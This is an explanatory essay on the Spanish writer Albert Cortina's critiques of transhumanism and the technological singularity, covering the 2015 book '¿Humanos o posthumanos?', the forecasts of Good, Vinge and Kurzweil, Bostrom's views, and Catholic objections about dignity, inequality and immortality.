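# Albert Cortina on the technological singularity, Ray Kurzweil and superintelligent AI

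## Albert Cortina and the debate on humans and posthumans

Albert Cortina (Barcelona, 1961) is a lawyer and urban planner who has written in Spanish and Catalan since 2013 about the technological singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee. The best-known advocate of this forecast is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. Cortina comments on it, mostly critically, from the standpoint of law, ethics and Catholic faith. His main work on the subject is *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* ("Humans or posthumans?"), a 2015 book that he and the biologist Miquel-Àngel Serra compiled from two of their own newspaper articles and the replies of 213 other people.

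The philosopher Adela Cortina, who wrote *Los desafíos éticos del transhumanismo* (2022), is a different person from Albert Cortina. Jordi Serra del Pino, a futurist who contributed to the 2015 book and whom Albert Cortina often quotes, is not the co-author Serra.

### The vocabulary

Transhumanism is the movement to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, suffering and limited intelligence. Cortina (2015), in *Transhumanismo y singularidad tecnológica*, a paper for a summer course in Santander, traces the word to the biologist Julian Huxley, who proposed it in 1957 for the idea that humanity could transcend itself while man remained man. The present movement goes further. Cortina uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which includes a moral duty to raise human physical and mental capacities and to remove the unwanted parts of the human condition, including death.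 Because of that duty, the definition excludes people who merely tolerate such technology.

Human enhancement (in Spanish, *mejoramiento humano*) is the use of technology to raise the abilities of healthy people rather than to cure illness. The same technology can often do both. An artificial leg treats an amputee by letting them walk, but it is also an enhancement if it outruns a healthy leg. Cortina quotes a 2012 definition from the European Parliament's technology assessment unit, which covers any science-based intervention in the body meant to improve individual performance, but leaves out the aim of improving the species. He finds this too narrow and prefers "perfecting the human project", meaning the development of the whole person and of humanity together. So when he praises "improvement", he often doesn't mean implants or gene editing.

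A transhuman is a human in transition, with some abilities raised by technology above the normal range. A posthuman is a being, biological or artificial, whose abilities so exceed ours that it no longer counts as human. The line between humans and transhumans is not sharp. In Valors' March 2015 interview, *Albert Cortina* (2015), Cortina said that "prehumans", humans and transhumans already live side by side.

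Authors also define the singularity differently. In a 2016 article in *El País*, Cortina and Serra report a version in which human intelligence also merges with technology, so that the non-biological intelligence of posthumans comes to prevail. This version combines several predictions that could come true separately. For example, people could add a good deal of machinery to their bodies without any machine surpassing them, and the reverse is also possible.

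### From town planning to Poblet

Cortina trained in law and planning at two Barcelona universities, not in computing or biology. Since 1992 he has run a practice called Estudio DTUM, whose initials stand for the Spanish words for law, territory, urban planning and environment. He advises governments and private clients on cities and landscapes and has taught the ethics of land use. He came to the subject through the "smart city", where sensors and data systems take over part of running a place. The Catalan architects' association, on arquitectes.cat, announced a session with him titled "Technological singularity and urban ecology", on the premise that technologies meant to alter bodies will also alter buildings and streets. By the time of an interview in a religious magazine, Hogar de la Madre's *Transhumanismo* (2018), Cortina had turned, after more than 25 years of planning, to defending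 the human condition against transhumanism.

The turn began in June 2013, when Cortina and Serra attended an international workshop on human enhancement at Poblet, a Cistercian monastery in Catalonia whose prior, Lluc Torcal, is also a physicist. (Cortina later wrote July, but the 2015 book and an interview from the same year both give June.) Gennaro Auletta of the Gregorian University in Rome, who taught the workshop, did not oppose enhancement. In *Human enhancement y auto-trascendencia humana*, Auletta (2014) welcomed a science that put the human being back at the centre, and argued that longer life in good health would benefit all of society, since older people could guide the young through constant change. He wanted people to gain more control over themselves, but worried that political, military or commercial bodies might gain control over them. He preferred regenerative medicine to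 microchips because he saw it as gentler. Cortina therefore met the subject in a Catholic setting that was quite hopeful about it, and some of that hope remained in his early statements.

### Two articles and a year of replies

In September 2013, Cortina and Serra proposed a public debate to *La Vanguardia*, the Barcelona daily, which printed their paired articles on 29 September. Cortina wrote on the singularity and Serra on enhancement. *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* (Cortina and Serra, 2015) reprints both articles in full.

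The first half of Cortina's short article is exposition. He sets out Kurzweil's forecast, identifies Kurzweil as a leading transhumanist, gives Bostrom's definition of transhumanism and separates the transhuman from the posthuman. A paragraph on smart cities leads him to ask whether networked intelligence will bring a democratic "noocracy" (rule by a collective mind, with power spread widely) or a cybernetic totalitarianism, and he leaves the question open. In the rest of the article, he sets out his beliefs that human beings balance a biological condition with a spiritual dimension, that love and altruism are the key mechanisms of human evolution, and that evolution moves towards the Spirit. He grounds ethics in natural law, a moral order that reason can find in the cosmos. He concludes that conscience, moral principle and a just democracy should fix limits that no technology may cross,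 because otherwise a few posthumans might come to dominate everyone else.

In the article, Cortina asks whether people are ready for the singularity and on what terms they should meet it. He does not dispute the forecast, and he gives no reasons of his own for thinking that the singularity will or will not arrive.

Serra was the more openly hostile of the two. He warned that transhumanist enhancement would eventually lead to the disappearance of the human species, perhaps after a period of submission to posthumans. He wrote that changes to the brain might compromise the freedom to deliberate, and that the rich would probably get the improvements first. He also pointed out that codes of bioethics forbid genetic changes to the germ line (the cells that pass genes to the next generation) to keep the human inheritance intact.

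Replies started to arrive within two days. The geographer Jaume Busquets observed that people have always extended their bodies with tools, but that turning those extensions inwards, as far as the brain, is new. He also pointed out a weakness in Cortina's optimism, which is that hatred and selfishness belong to human nature as much as love and altruism do. Salvador Simó, an occupational therapist, thought it wrong to dream of eternal life while tens of thousands of people die every day amid general indifference. Francisco Martín, a doctoral student in sociology, objected that a chip might need some scarce element, so there might never be enough chips for everyone. The debate stayed open for twelve months and drew 223 texts from 213 people, by Cortina's count in La Vanguardia's *Albert Cortina* (2015).

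### The book and its reception

Fragmenta Editorial published the book in March 2015, with 24 photographs by David Molina, and the royalties went to a foundation for people with intellectual disabilities. The book has 525 pages in three parts. The two founding articles take up about five pages and the replies about 450. In the last part, Cortina and Serra return with questions for further discussion. There are 250 of them under 51 key words, according to Ruiz (2015) in *Nuevos delirios a la sombra de la tecnología*.

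The list of contributors is long and mixed. It includes Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, the philosopher Victoria Camps, the physicists Jorge Wagensberg and David Jou, the Tibetan Buddhist monk Thubten Wangchen and Federico Mayor Zaragoza, a professor of biochemistry. Ruiz counted Catholics, Jews, Muslims, Sufis, Buddhists, Bahá'ís and non-believers among the voices. More than 200 people came to the launch at La Pedrera in Barcelona on 23 March, as Muñoz (2015), in *¿Humanos o posthumanos?*, reported, to hear Camps debate with the former industry minister Joan Majó and the philosopher Francesc Torralba. The book lasted, too. Salmerón (2021), in *La editorial Fragmenta reedita "¿Humanos o posthumanos?"*, announced a third edition and credited the work with more than 150 press items and over a hundred related events, some of them in Latin America. (Salmerón and Muñoz both speak of 215 participants,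 which is the 213 plus, presumably, the two coordinators.)

Ruiz, a philosopher at the Catholic University of Valencia, liked the originality of moving a web debate onto paper and valued the key words as a guide, but she found the book repetitive because so many contributors make points that others have already made. García Cuadrado (2016), reviewing *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* for the journal *Scripta Theologica*, called it an experimental book, halfway between popularisation and free debate, and more useful for learning about public opinion than about scholarship. He found positions ranging from nihilism to evolutionary fatalism, but contributors generally leaned against posthumanism, though almost all accepted technology that heals. The most common objection was inequality, since enhancement would create an elite and leave the rest defenceless. Many contributors also appealed to "nature",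 but they used the word in such different senses that García Cuadrado judged the concept rather diffuse.

García Cuadrado also warned that the debate was not a referendum, since the participants were educated and came mainly from Barcelona. The selection was probably even narrower, because in their acknowledgements Cortina and Serra thank four of the contributors for conversation or guidance: Torcal, Camps, the Jesuit Xavier Melloni and the environmental scientist Josep M. Mallarach. The first nine people to reply include two architects, a geographer, a lawyer and an interior designer, but nobody who works on artificial intelligence. The replies are decent evidence of what thoughtful people in Cortina's circles feared and hoped in 2013 and 2014, but they have almost no bearing on whether machines will overtake human beings.

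### Whose words are they?

Cortina kept using other people's words after 2015, which makes his own opinion harder to identify than it looks. The clearest case is *¿Humanos o posthumanos?* (Cortina, 2020), an essay for the website Frontiere with the same title as the book. Its body consists of twenty quotations from nineteen people, including Cortina himself, joined by short phrases. Cortina begins one sentence with "Personally" but continues it with a first-person quotation from José M. Feliu, a personnel and quality director, who hopes that human beings will keep their dignity, freedom and emotions.

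The people Cortina quotes sometimes disagree or use the same term differently. In the same essay, the priest Lucio Adrián Ruiz says that only human beings can think, love and decide, while Melloni asks whether artificial brains might be able to receive consciousness. The biologist and physicist Ricard Solé says that a world with proper education for all would probably be posthuman already, which is not what Bostrom or Kurzweil mean by the term. Cortina presents these statements side by side without choosing between them. The Santander paper likewise includes long passages from Serra del Pino on artificial life as the next dominant species, and then from the philosopher Jordi Pigem, who calls artificial intelligence a contradiction in terms. Cortina presumably finds these views worth hearing, but he may not share all of them.

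*El Mundo* (2015) quotes Cortina as saying that people will not age and will overcome even death. This is best read as a summary of what transhumanists expect rather than as his own prediction, because two months later, in *El País*, he and Serra attributed the same programme to "the transhumanist movement" and called its talk of cybernetic immortality utopian.

His tone also changed, so an undated quotation from Cortina can mislead. In *¿Humanos o posthumanos?*, an interview for the magazine *Ethic* (Peñas, 2015), he described his outlook as "techno-optimist" and insisted that society should not hold back this stage of evolution, only humanise it. In the Frontiere essay five years later, he called transhumanism a "globalist agenda" that was advancing unstoppably, and argued instead for an "advanced humanism" that puts technology at the service of people.

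### Later writings on the singularity

The main texts after the 2015 book are these:

- **September 2015.** The Santander paper, on the three things transhumanists promise: superlongevity, superwellbeing and superintelligence, the last being an intellect far above the best human minds in nearly every field.
- **January 2016.** The *El País* article with Serra, probably the most compact statement of their joint position.
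- **2016.** Cortina and Serra (2016), in *Humanidad Infinita*, collected the lectures from the Santander course. Cortina's chapter opens the volume. The AI researcher Ramón López de Mántaras doubts in the next one that the singularity will come, and the engineer Eduardo Fernández then expects it.
- **February 2020.** The Frontiere essay.
- **November 2021.** Gaudiano and Cortina (2021), in *¿A dónde lleva el Transhumanismo?*, a magazine feature on transhumanism as an ideology that seeks a new image of the human being.
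- **June and July 2024.** "Technocratic Paradigm vs. Comprehensive Human Development" and Exaudi's *Cyberimmortality*, the second of them after a round table in Madrid with the biologist María Blasco. Exaudi is a Catholic news outlet. Earlier that June Cortina, by then a professor at the International University of Catalonia, had addressed a meeting of Spanish bishops and theologians, as Exaudi's *A look at Transhumanism from Theology* relates.
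- **September and October 2025.** "Transhumanism and Prophetic Knowledge" and "Immortality: A Christian Transhumanism?", also in Exaudi.
- **June 2026.** "Magnifica Humanitas", the longest of the Exaudi essays on the dated list in Exaudi's *Posthumanism*.

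## What the singularity thinkers predict, and how Cortina presents it

The forecast that Cortina retells predates Kurzweil's work. The British statistician I. J. Good argued around 1960 that machines would eventually design better machines. The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the outcome in 1993, and Kurzweil added the dates that most people now associate with it. Their arguments differ enough that one could be wrong without undermining the others.

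### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

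In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had already described a version of the explosion that only requires a machine good enough to design a better one. The machine doesn't have to beat people at everything else. This makes the argument stronger, since a fairly narrow machine could start the process. Good left open whether the result would be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

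The argument depends on how hard each improvement is to find, not on any trend in computer hardware. If every generation of machines designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, capability grows about 117-fold after fifty generations. If improvements get harder to find, so that the gains are 10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, the machines keep improving for ever but never become more than about 21 per cent better than the first one. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong, because his reasoning is compatible with both cases.

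He expected the first such machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought before they could build it. He wrote that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. He thought one would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did.

### Vinge's four routes

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four ways to get there:

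- Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman intelligence.
- The links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge based his timing on hardware's steady progress over the previous few decades. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

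Vinge based his expectation of sudden change on an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Human beings can imagine the results of an action before trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds running such simulations much faster still would be as far beyond us as we are beyond the lower animals. He therefore used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which we cannot forecast, because our present models of the world no longer apply.

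Vinge called linking people more closely with computers "intelligence amplification". He thought this route was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. Some of his proposals were modest, such as having teams of people and computers play in chess tournaments. He also pointed out that a brain link carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke victims. He had hoped that this route would also be safer, but he came to doubt it. He worried that amplifying individuals could create "a rather sinister elite", and that because humans evolved through deadly competition, a machine built from scratch might turn out gentler than an enhanced person.

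Vinge also took seriously the possibility that the singularity would not happen. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, some participants estimated that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power, while others suspected they fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If the pessimists were right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. The world would then have some very powerful computers but no singularity. But if a singularity was possible at all, he thought no law could stop it, because each advance offered too great an economic and military advantage.

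### Kurzweil's curve and its dates

Kurzweil's case rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next, as when engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's chips. Any one technology eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil argues that another then takes over. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. He therefore expects exponential improvement to continue in the long run even when a particular kind of chip stops improving.

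In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that a machine would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he expects tiny robots in the brain's blood vessels to connect the neocortex, the outer layer that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. He calls this merger the singularity, and says it would eventually give people millions of times their biological computing power.

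Kurzweil's date of 2045 is closer to Vinge's than it looks. Vinge's singularity is the arrival of minds greater than ours, which on Kurzweil's timetable would come soon after 2029, around the end of the range Vinge predicted. Kurzweil allows the extra years up to 2045 for people to merge with the machines.

Dates like these depend heavily on the rate of doubling. Suppose that some goal requires a billion times today's computing capacity:

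| Capacity doubles every | Growth in 30 years | Time to grow a billionfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 1.07 billion times | 30 years |
| 18 months | about 1.05 million times | 45 years |
| 2 years | 32,768 times | 60 years |

Capacity that doubles every year doubles thirty times in thirty years, compared with fifteen times if it doubles every two years. Both rates look like rapid progress to anyone living through them, but after thirty years the faster one has produced 32,768 times as much capacity. A forecaster who starts in 2015 and expects yearly doubling to reach the goal in 2045 would have to wait until 2075 at the slower rate.

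Errors in estimating the brain's computing capacity change the predicted date less than one might expect. Hardware that falls short of the brain by a factor of a thousand needs about 10 doublings to catch up, and hardware that falls short by a factor of ten billion needs about 33. If capacity doubles every year, the two sides at Vinge's workshop were only about 23 years apart, even though their estimates of the brain differed by a factor of ten million. This is a real strength of Kurzweil's method, since he can be badly wrong about the brain and still be roughly right about the date. But he has to be right that the doubling continues and that greater capacity can be turned into greater intelligence. Vinge expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

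### The race in Cortina's Santander paper

In the September 2015 paper, Cortina first announces his own advanced humanism, then says he will set out the transhumanists' worldview instead. He presents it as an evolutionary race between artificial and human intelligence. In this account, artificial intelligence improves almost exponentially, learns daily and makes more decisions by itself, while biological limits and cultural conditioning make human intelligence slower and less effective. Transhumanists regard the trend as irreversible, and their main solution is human enhancement, so that people can keep pace.

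Enhancement first produces transhumans. Human and artificial intelligence then fuse irreversibly, and posthumans emerge as a new species or a new kind of technological organism. Cortina notes that some transhumanists also expect human consciousness to merge with a technological "consciousness", and he puts the second "consciousness" in quotation marks.

Cortina quotes the transhumanist Marco Santini for the claim that brains are slow. Santini writes that signals in the brain travel at only a few hundred metres per second and that electronics is already millions of times faster. He expects billions of tiny robots to scan the brain from inside, so that people can make backup copies of themselves and reinstall themselves on better hardware. This proposed transfer of a person's mind to a computer is called mind uploading, and it differs from adding computing power to a living brain.

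Most of Cortina's own material on machine progress concerns supercomputers. He reports an American plan for a machine that performs a billion billion calculations per second, and repeats the researcher Mariano Vázquez's remark that the most powerful computer of 1993 was equal to an iPad 4. He also says that processors are nearing the physical limits of miniaturisation, so designers must use more and more of them, and that energy consumption is becoming the fundamental problem. This matters for the forecast because a doubling achieved by buying more chips and electricity is harder to sustain than one achieved by making better chips. Cortina doesn't make this connection and moves straight on to the transhumanists' expectations.

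### Three promises

Cortina organises the rest of the paper around superintelligence, superlongevity and superwellbeing. The British Institute of Posthuman Studies had already built an introductory video around the same three ideas, which it linked to Kurzweil, Aubrey de Grey and David Pearce respectively, according to *New video series aims to popularize transhumanism; Kickstarter launched* (2013).

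Cortina describes the promise of superintelligence as follows. Growing computing power will eventually produce an artificial intelligence, perhaps even one with a simulated consciousness, and people who choose to integrate with it will gain its abilities. The transhumanists he cites add that we already live in symbiosis with technology, since a smartphone lets anyone send thoughts across the planet and consult the world's recorded knowledge. Good's argument, by contrast, involves neither consciousness nor integration, because a machine that designs better machines would start the explosion with or without them.

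De Grey, who researches ageing, aims for superlongevity. He thinks society is wrongly resigned to ageing, the largest cause of fatal disease in the Western world. His programme, SENS, treats ageing as an engineering problem. Metabolism constantly damages the body, and doctors would repair, replace or neutralise the damaged structures before the damage became dangerous, keeping total damage at the level of a young adult. De Grey doesn't propose to redesign metabolism itself. Cortina also describes more distant proposals, including blood-cell-sized robots that correct errors in DNA and a Russian project, Avatar 2045, to move minds into artificial bodies.

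Cortina asks whether such a long life would be boring. Transhumanists reply that the same robots will also expand people's intelligence and experience. Vinge had raised a similar worry, that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a repeating tape loop. He thought anyone who wanted to live indefinitely would have to keep growing, and might eventually feel little kinship with the person they once were. Very long lives may therefore require superintelligence, but de Grey's repairs could add decades without it.

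The idea of superwellbeing comes from the philosopher Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering. He argues that natural selection shaped us to survive and pass on genes, not to be happy, so a large and lasting gain in wellbeing requires changes to our genes. The genes a child inherits are now a matter of chance, and Pearce wants parents to improve the odds. Cortina asks his readers the transhumanists' question: if you could choose your child's tendency to depression, anxiety or jealousy, would you choose a high one? IEET's *What is Transhumanism?* (2014), a short guide to the same three promises, quotes Pearce on eliminating, "even in insects", all experience below "hedonic zero", the point where feelings turn unpleasant.

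Cortina adds Peter Diamandis and Steven Kotler's idea of "abundance" to Pearce's programme. They think that within a generation technology could provide everyone with goods and services once reserved for the rich. Diamandis imagines nine billion people with clean water, nutritious food, affordable housing, personalised education, first-class medical care and clean energy.

Cortina likes the prediction of superwellbeing and abundance best. He writes that in a time of wars, refugees and economic crisis, these seem remote, strange and even absurd, but also hopeful ("esperanzador"). He agrees with the transhumanists that in a connected world, solving a problem anywhere means solving it everywhere. He also approves of the sharing economy, including shared cars, house swaps and crowdfunding, and suggests that sharing may make people happier than virtual realities can. So he mostly hopes for things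 that don't require a singularity, such as clean water.

### How accurate is the account?

Cortina's summary of Kurzweil is mostly faithful. In the 2005 book, Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. Cortina follows him in describing how technology merges with human intelligence in the fifth, and how intelligence then spreads through the universe in the sixth. But Cortina describes the outcome as the triumph of the non-biological intelligence "of the posthumans", whereas Kurzweil insists that the merged civilisation will still be human, because he thinks going beyond our limits is what makes us human. Much of the disagreement between them would be about whether this outcome replaces humanity, as the paper suggests to its readers, or continues it, as Kurzweil believes.

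Cortina also gives no date for Kurzweil's singularity beyond "within some years", and says nothing about the law of accelerating returns beyond the word "exponential". Readers cannot tell from the paper what would count against the forecast. *La tecnología nos hará inmortales* (2015), an El Mundo article built around interviews with Cortina and Serra, wrongly gives Kurzweil's date as 2024 instead of 2045. The error is in the journalist's introduction, not in Cortina's remarks. The philosopher Adela Cortina gives the correct year, but objects that a dated promise of this kind is utopian and not scientific.

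The Santander paper, including its bibliography, and the *El País* article of January 2016 do not mention Good or Vinge. As Ruiz noted, Cortina's first article on the singularity concentrates on Kurzweil and Bostrom. Cortina is not known to have discussed Vinge's essay, though he may do so in his chapter in *Humanidad Infinita* or in the closing part of the 2015 book.

Cortina writes that the singularity will bring changes that nobody living before it could understand or predict. He attributes this to Kurzweil, but it is Vinge's main idea and fits him better, since Kurzweil confidently describes what will happen afterwards. Cortina himself repeats some of Kurzweil's predictions a few lines later. His omission of Good is more serious. Without Good's argument, Cortina bases his forecast of superhuman machines on trends in computing, so a sceptic who showed that the trends were slowing would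 seem to have refuted the whole forecast. Good's intelligence explosion could still happen on slower hardware if machines became good enough at research.

The clearest mistake is crediting Bostrom with a view that is really Kurzweil's. In the Santander paper, Cortina wrote that "the transhumanists" believe merging with artificial intelligence would launch humanity into a period of superintelligence. Four months later, in *El País*, he and Serra published almost the same sentence but attributed the opinion to Bostrom. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ credits Kurzweil with a very similar prediction.

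Bostrom had published his own account, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, in The Conversation in September 2014. The five ways were AI modelled loosely on the brain, AI derived from mathematical first principles, brute computing force, digitally copying a human brain, and an indirect path in which people first improve their own biological intelligence. Merging with an AI is not among them. The closest is brain copying, which could in principle preserve someone's beliefs and personality, but Bostrom thought a cruder process would come first and produce a distorted, only roughly human mind.

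Bostrom also doubted the value of brain implants. In his book *Superintelligence*, which Cortina lists in the Santander bibliography, he argued that healthy people would gain little from brain surgery that they could not get more safely from an ordinary computer. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and the bottleneck is the brain's ability to make sense of that data. An implant that removed this bottleneck would have to do most of the brain's processing, so it would already be a human-level AI and would not need to be inside the body.

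Bostrom's article also counts against the central step in the race that Cortina describes. Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, favoured enhancing human intelligence, but not so that people could "keep up with the machines", because he thought the limits of machine hardware lie far beyond those of any biological brain. He expected enhancement to make machines overtake us sooner, since cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thought it worthwhile on balance, because a more competent generation would then be in charge of the transition.

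## Cortina's ethical, social and religious objections

Most of Cortina's objections follow from his view of what a human being is, whereas Bostrom judges enhancement mainly by its consequences. Cortina seldom states his premises, so readers have to infer his reasoning.

### More than intelligence

Cortina's most basic objection is that transhumanists are trying to improve the wrong thing. In the Santander paper, he draws on Torcal, the prior of Poblet, who holds that a human being has bodily, psychological, spiritual and social dimensions. For Torcal, a technology improves people only if they can integrate it into all of these and grow as human beings. Cortina told Hogar de la Madre in 2018 that transhumanists reduce the human being to the brain and to "logical-calculating" intelligence, and disconnect the brain from the heart. If Torcal and Cortina are both right, making someone far more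 intelligent doesn't by itself improve the person.

The second premise is the weaker one. Pearce's whole programme is about suffering and happiness, so he would presumably count a brilliant but miserable posthuman as a failure. Two of Cortina's own later essays, both first published in 2019, contain further counter-examples. In *Immortality*, Cortina (2025) reports that Max More and other transhumanists defend a right to modify one's emotions as well as one's body and cognition. In *Transhumanism and Prophetic Knowledge*, Cortina (2025) describes the movement's aim as physical, mental and moral improvement.

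Even if transhumanists cared only about intelligence, the argument would show only that more intelligence is not enough. Learning to read develops a single capacity and doesn't make anyone kinder, but it is still an improvement. To show that enhancement is harmful, Cortina would need evidence that raising intelligence damages the other dimensions, and he offers none.

His objection works better against ranking people by ability. According to Exaudi's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a commentary on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of the same name, the Pope finds "particularly insidious" the idea that people must earn their worth, so that efficient people are worth more. In Catholic teaching, everyone has dignity simply by existing, and a person can "have more" without "being more". Bostrom's definition of transhumanism doesn't contradict this, but people who had paid a great deal to become more capable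 might find it hard to keep believing it.

### Who gets enhanced, and who controls them

Cortina and Serra made the political case most directly in their January 2016 newspaper article. They thought it urgent to stop enhancement from becoming a privilege of the rich, or of an undemocratic "noocracy" that dominates the world. They also feared that people would become sensors or technological products, serving private interests and the unrestrained forces of the market or war.

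Someone could accept the fear of an elite without the fear of becoming a product, or the reverse, because they rest on different assumptions. The first assumes that most people cannot afford enhancement and that early buyers can turn their head start into lasting power. The second assumes that the supplier keeps some control over the technology once it is in the body.

Kurzweil addresses cost in *The Singularity Is Near*, where he argues that new technologies start out expensive and work badly, then become better and cheaper until nearly everyone can have them, as happened with mobile phones. The Santander paper contains a similar argument from Diamandis and Kotler, who think three further forces will spread abundance: small do-it-yourself groups, rich philanthropists, and the poorest billion people as they join the global economy. Their example of a small group is the biologist Craig Venter's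 private project, which matched the American government in the race to sequence the human genome.

How much this helps depends on how quickly the price falls. If an implant cost a million dollars and the price halved every two years, it would cost just under a thousand dollars after twenty years. People who waited twenty years for a mobile phone suffered little lasting harm. But if the implant made its owners better at investing, inventing and winning elections, they would have twenty years to write the rules for everyone else, including who may buy one. The surgery might also stay expensive, because surgeons' time doesn't get cheaper as fast as chips do.

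Falling prices would not solve the problem of control and could make it worse, because an employer can more easily insist on a fifty-dollar implant than on a million-dollar one. In the 2018 interview, Cortina complained that technology corporations already absorb people's knowledge through services that users willingly accept because they seem free. He also said that some Swedish companies require employees to have a microchip, but the best-known Swedish scheme, at the Stockholm office hub Epicenter, was voluntary. He had better evidence about war. In the *Prophetic Knowledge* essay, he cites "Cyborg Soldier 2050", a study in which Pentagon experts discuss brain implants that would let soldiers send and receive data directly.

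By June 2024, control had become Cortina's main political theme. Exaudi reports that he warned Spanish bishops and theologians about "algocracy" (decision-making by algorithm), which he thought could displace traditional forms of government and create a totalitarian global power. He also expected technological and genetic castes. One of the texts for discussion at the meeting was by Bostrom, a leading transhumanist, on the need to make the benefits of progress safe and accessible to all humanity. He and Cortina want much the same access, but disagree about whether a world with posthumans could provide it.

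### The end of the species

In the January 2016 article, Cortina and Serra also wrote that people are now proposing, for the first time, to intervene directly in evolution, and that this could lead to our disappearance as a species. The argument needs roughly these steps:

1. Enough enhancement would produce beings who are no longer human.
2. These beings would replace us, either by force or because all our descendants would choose to join them.
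3. The end of humanity would be a grave loss, whatever came after it.
4. People should therefore not direct their own evolution that far.

Bostrom's "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) mostly attacks the third step. He argues that posthumans could have dignity too, in the sense of both full moral status and a noble or admirable character. Western societies once denied full moral status to women, non-white people and men without property, and later extended it to them, so he sees no reason why they could not extend it to posthumans too. In his view, dignity depends on what someone is and could become, not on their ancestry or how they came into existence. He adds that nature has also given us cancer and dementia, so being natural is not a good enough reason to keep a trait.

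Cortina lists Bostrom's paper in his Santander bibliography but doesn't answer it there. His own idea of dignity makes an answer difficult, because if a person's worth doesn't depend on performance, a child with altered genes has as much worth as the parents. Cortina could say that dignity belongs only to members of the human species, but he would then have to explain how much alteration puts a child outside the species.

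Bostrom is less convincing about the second step. He points out that people in modern societies already have very unequal abilities, yet the law protects the weak from the strong. This works largely because even the strongest person cannot overpower everyone else. Posthumans, by definition, would have abilities far beyond ours, and a group of them might be able to overpower the rest of us. Because Cortina's fear of domination doesn't depend on religious belief, it gives him a better argument against Bostrom than his appeal to human nature does.

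Cortina fairly reports the Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez's explanation of why the appeal to nature fails to persuade transhumanists. Critics such as Michael Sandel, Francis Fukuyama and Jürgen Habermas hold that some fundamental property of human beings strictly limits what anyone may do to them. Diéguez replies that people who don't believe in such a pre-established order have no reason to accept the limits, and hardly any transhumanists believe in one. Cortina doesn't argue that the order exists, but concludes that Christian philosophers and theologians should discuss how Christ's return will transform human nature. This may interest believers, but it gives secular transhumanists no argument to answer.

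### Endless life and eternity

The religious objection also begins by distinguishing the longer, perhaps unlimited, life that transhumanists offer from eternity in the Christian sense, which is a different way of existing. The sixth-century philosopher Boethius defined eternity as possessing the whole of an endless life at once, so a life of ten thousand years is no closer to it than a life of eighty. In the Santander paper, Cortina quotes the Jesuit Melloni on the difference between lasting and being immortal. He also quotes the priest Jaime de Cendra, who says that people can reach transcendence only through love, not through worldly means such as technology.

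Theologians have worked this out more carefully. Justo Domínguez (2019), in *Vida inmortal*, argues that a human mind kept going indefinitely by a superintelligent computer would not quite have what people usually mean by immortality. He bases his own account on the personal communion that Christians believe is the life of God. González López (2026) contrasts a "relative future", which people can build as a technical project, with an "absolute future", which only God can give.

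A transhumanist could accept all of this and remain a transhumanist. De Grey proposes to repair ageing bodies, and expecting the resurrection doesn't stop a Christian from having medical treatment, such as an operation for cancer. The distinction does count against transhumanists who promise "the death of death". It also counts against products like the avatar that Cortina describes from a company called Eternime. The company builds it from a person's memories and stories so that others can talk to it after the person dies, but it would not keep the person alive.

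Christians have long disputed whether technology could play any part in reaching eternal life. Cortina retells part of this dispute in the same essay, following a 2019 lecture by Miriam Fernández on Russian cosmism, a movement that began in the late nineteenth century. The philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov, a fervent Christian, thought humanity's common task was to overcome death through science and to resurrect everyone who had ever lived. He believed it would be wrong for the living to become immortal and leave their ancestors in the grave. His fellow cosmist Vladimir Soloviev objected that the path to the Kingdom of God is religious, not scientific, and that Fyodorov risked losing sight of God behind human achievements. Cortina is closer to Soloviev, since he warns readers against the transhumanists' "false" immortality.

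Some Catholic writers now use the word "transhumanism" for positions of their own. González López (2025), in *¿Es posible un transhumanismo cristiano?*, distinguishes strong, moderate and Christian forms of it and examines the conditions and limits of the Christian form. Mejía Fernández (2025), in *Transhumanismo integral*, a book about the desire to live for ever, combines the word with "integral", which Cortina and recent popes use for the development of the whole person. Mario Iceta, the Archbishop of Burgos, wrote the prologue. Outside Spain, *On the Magnificence of Humanity*, a Christian transhumanist response to Leo XIV, supports the Pope's view that people must balance technical development with moral cultivation.

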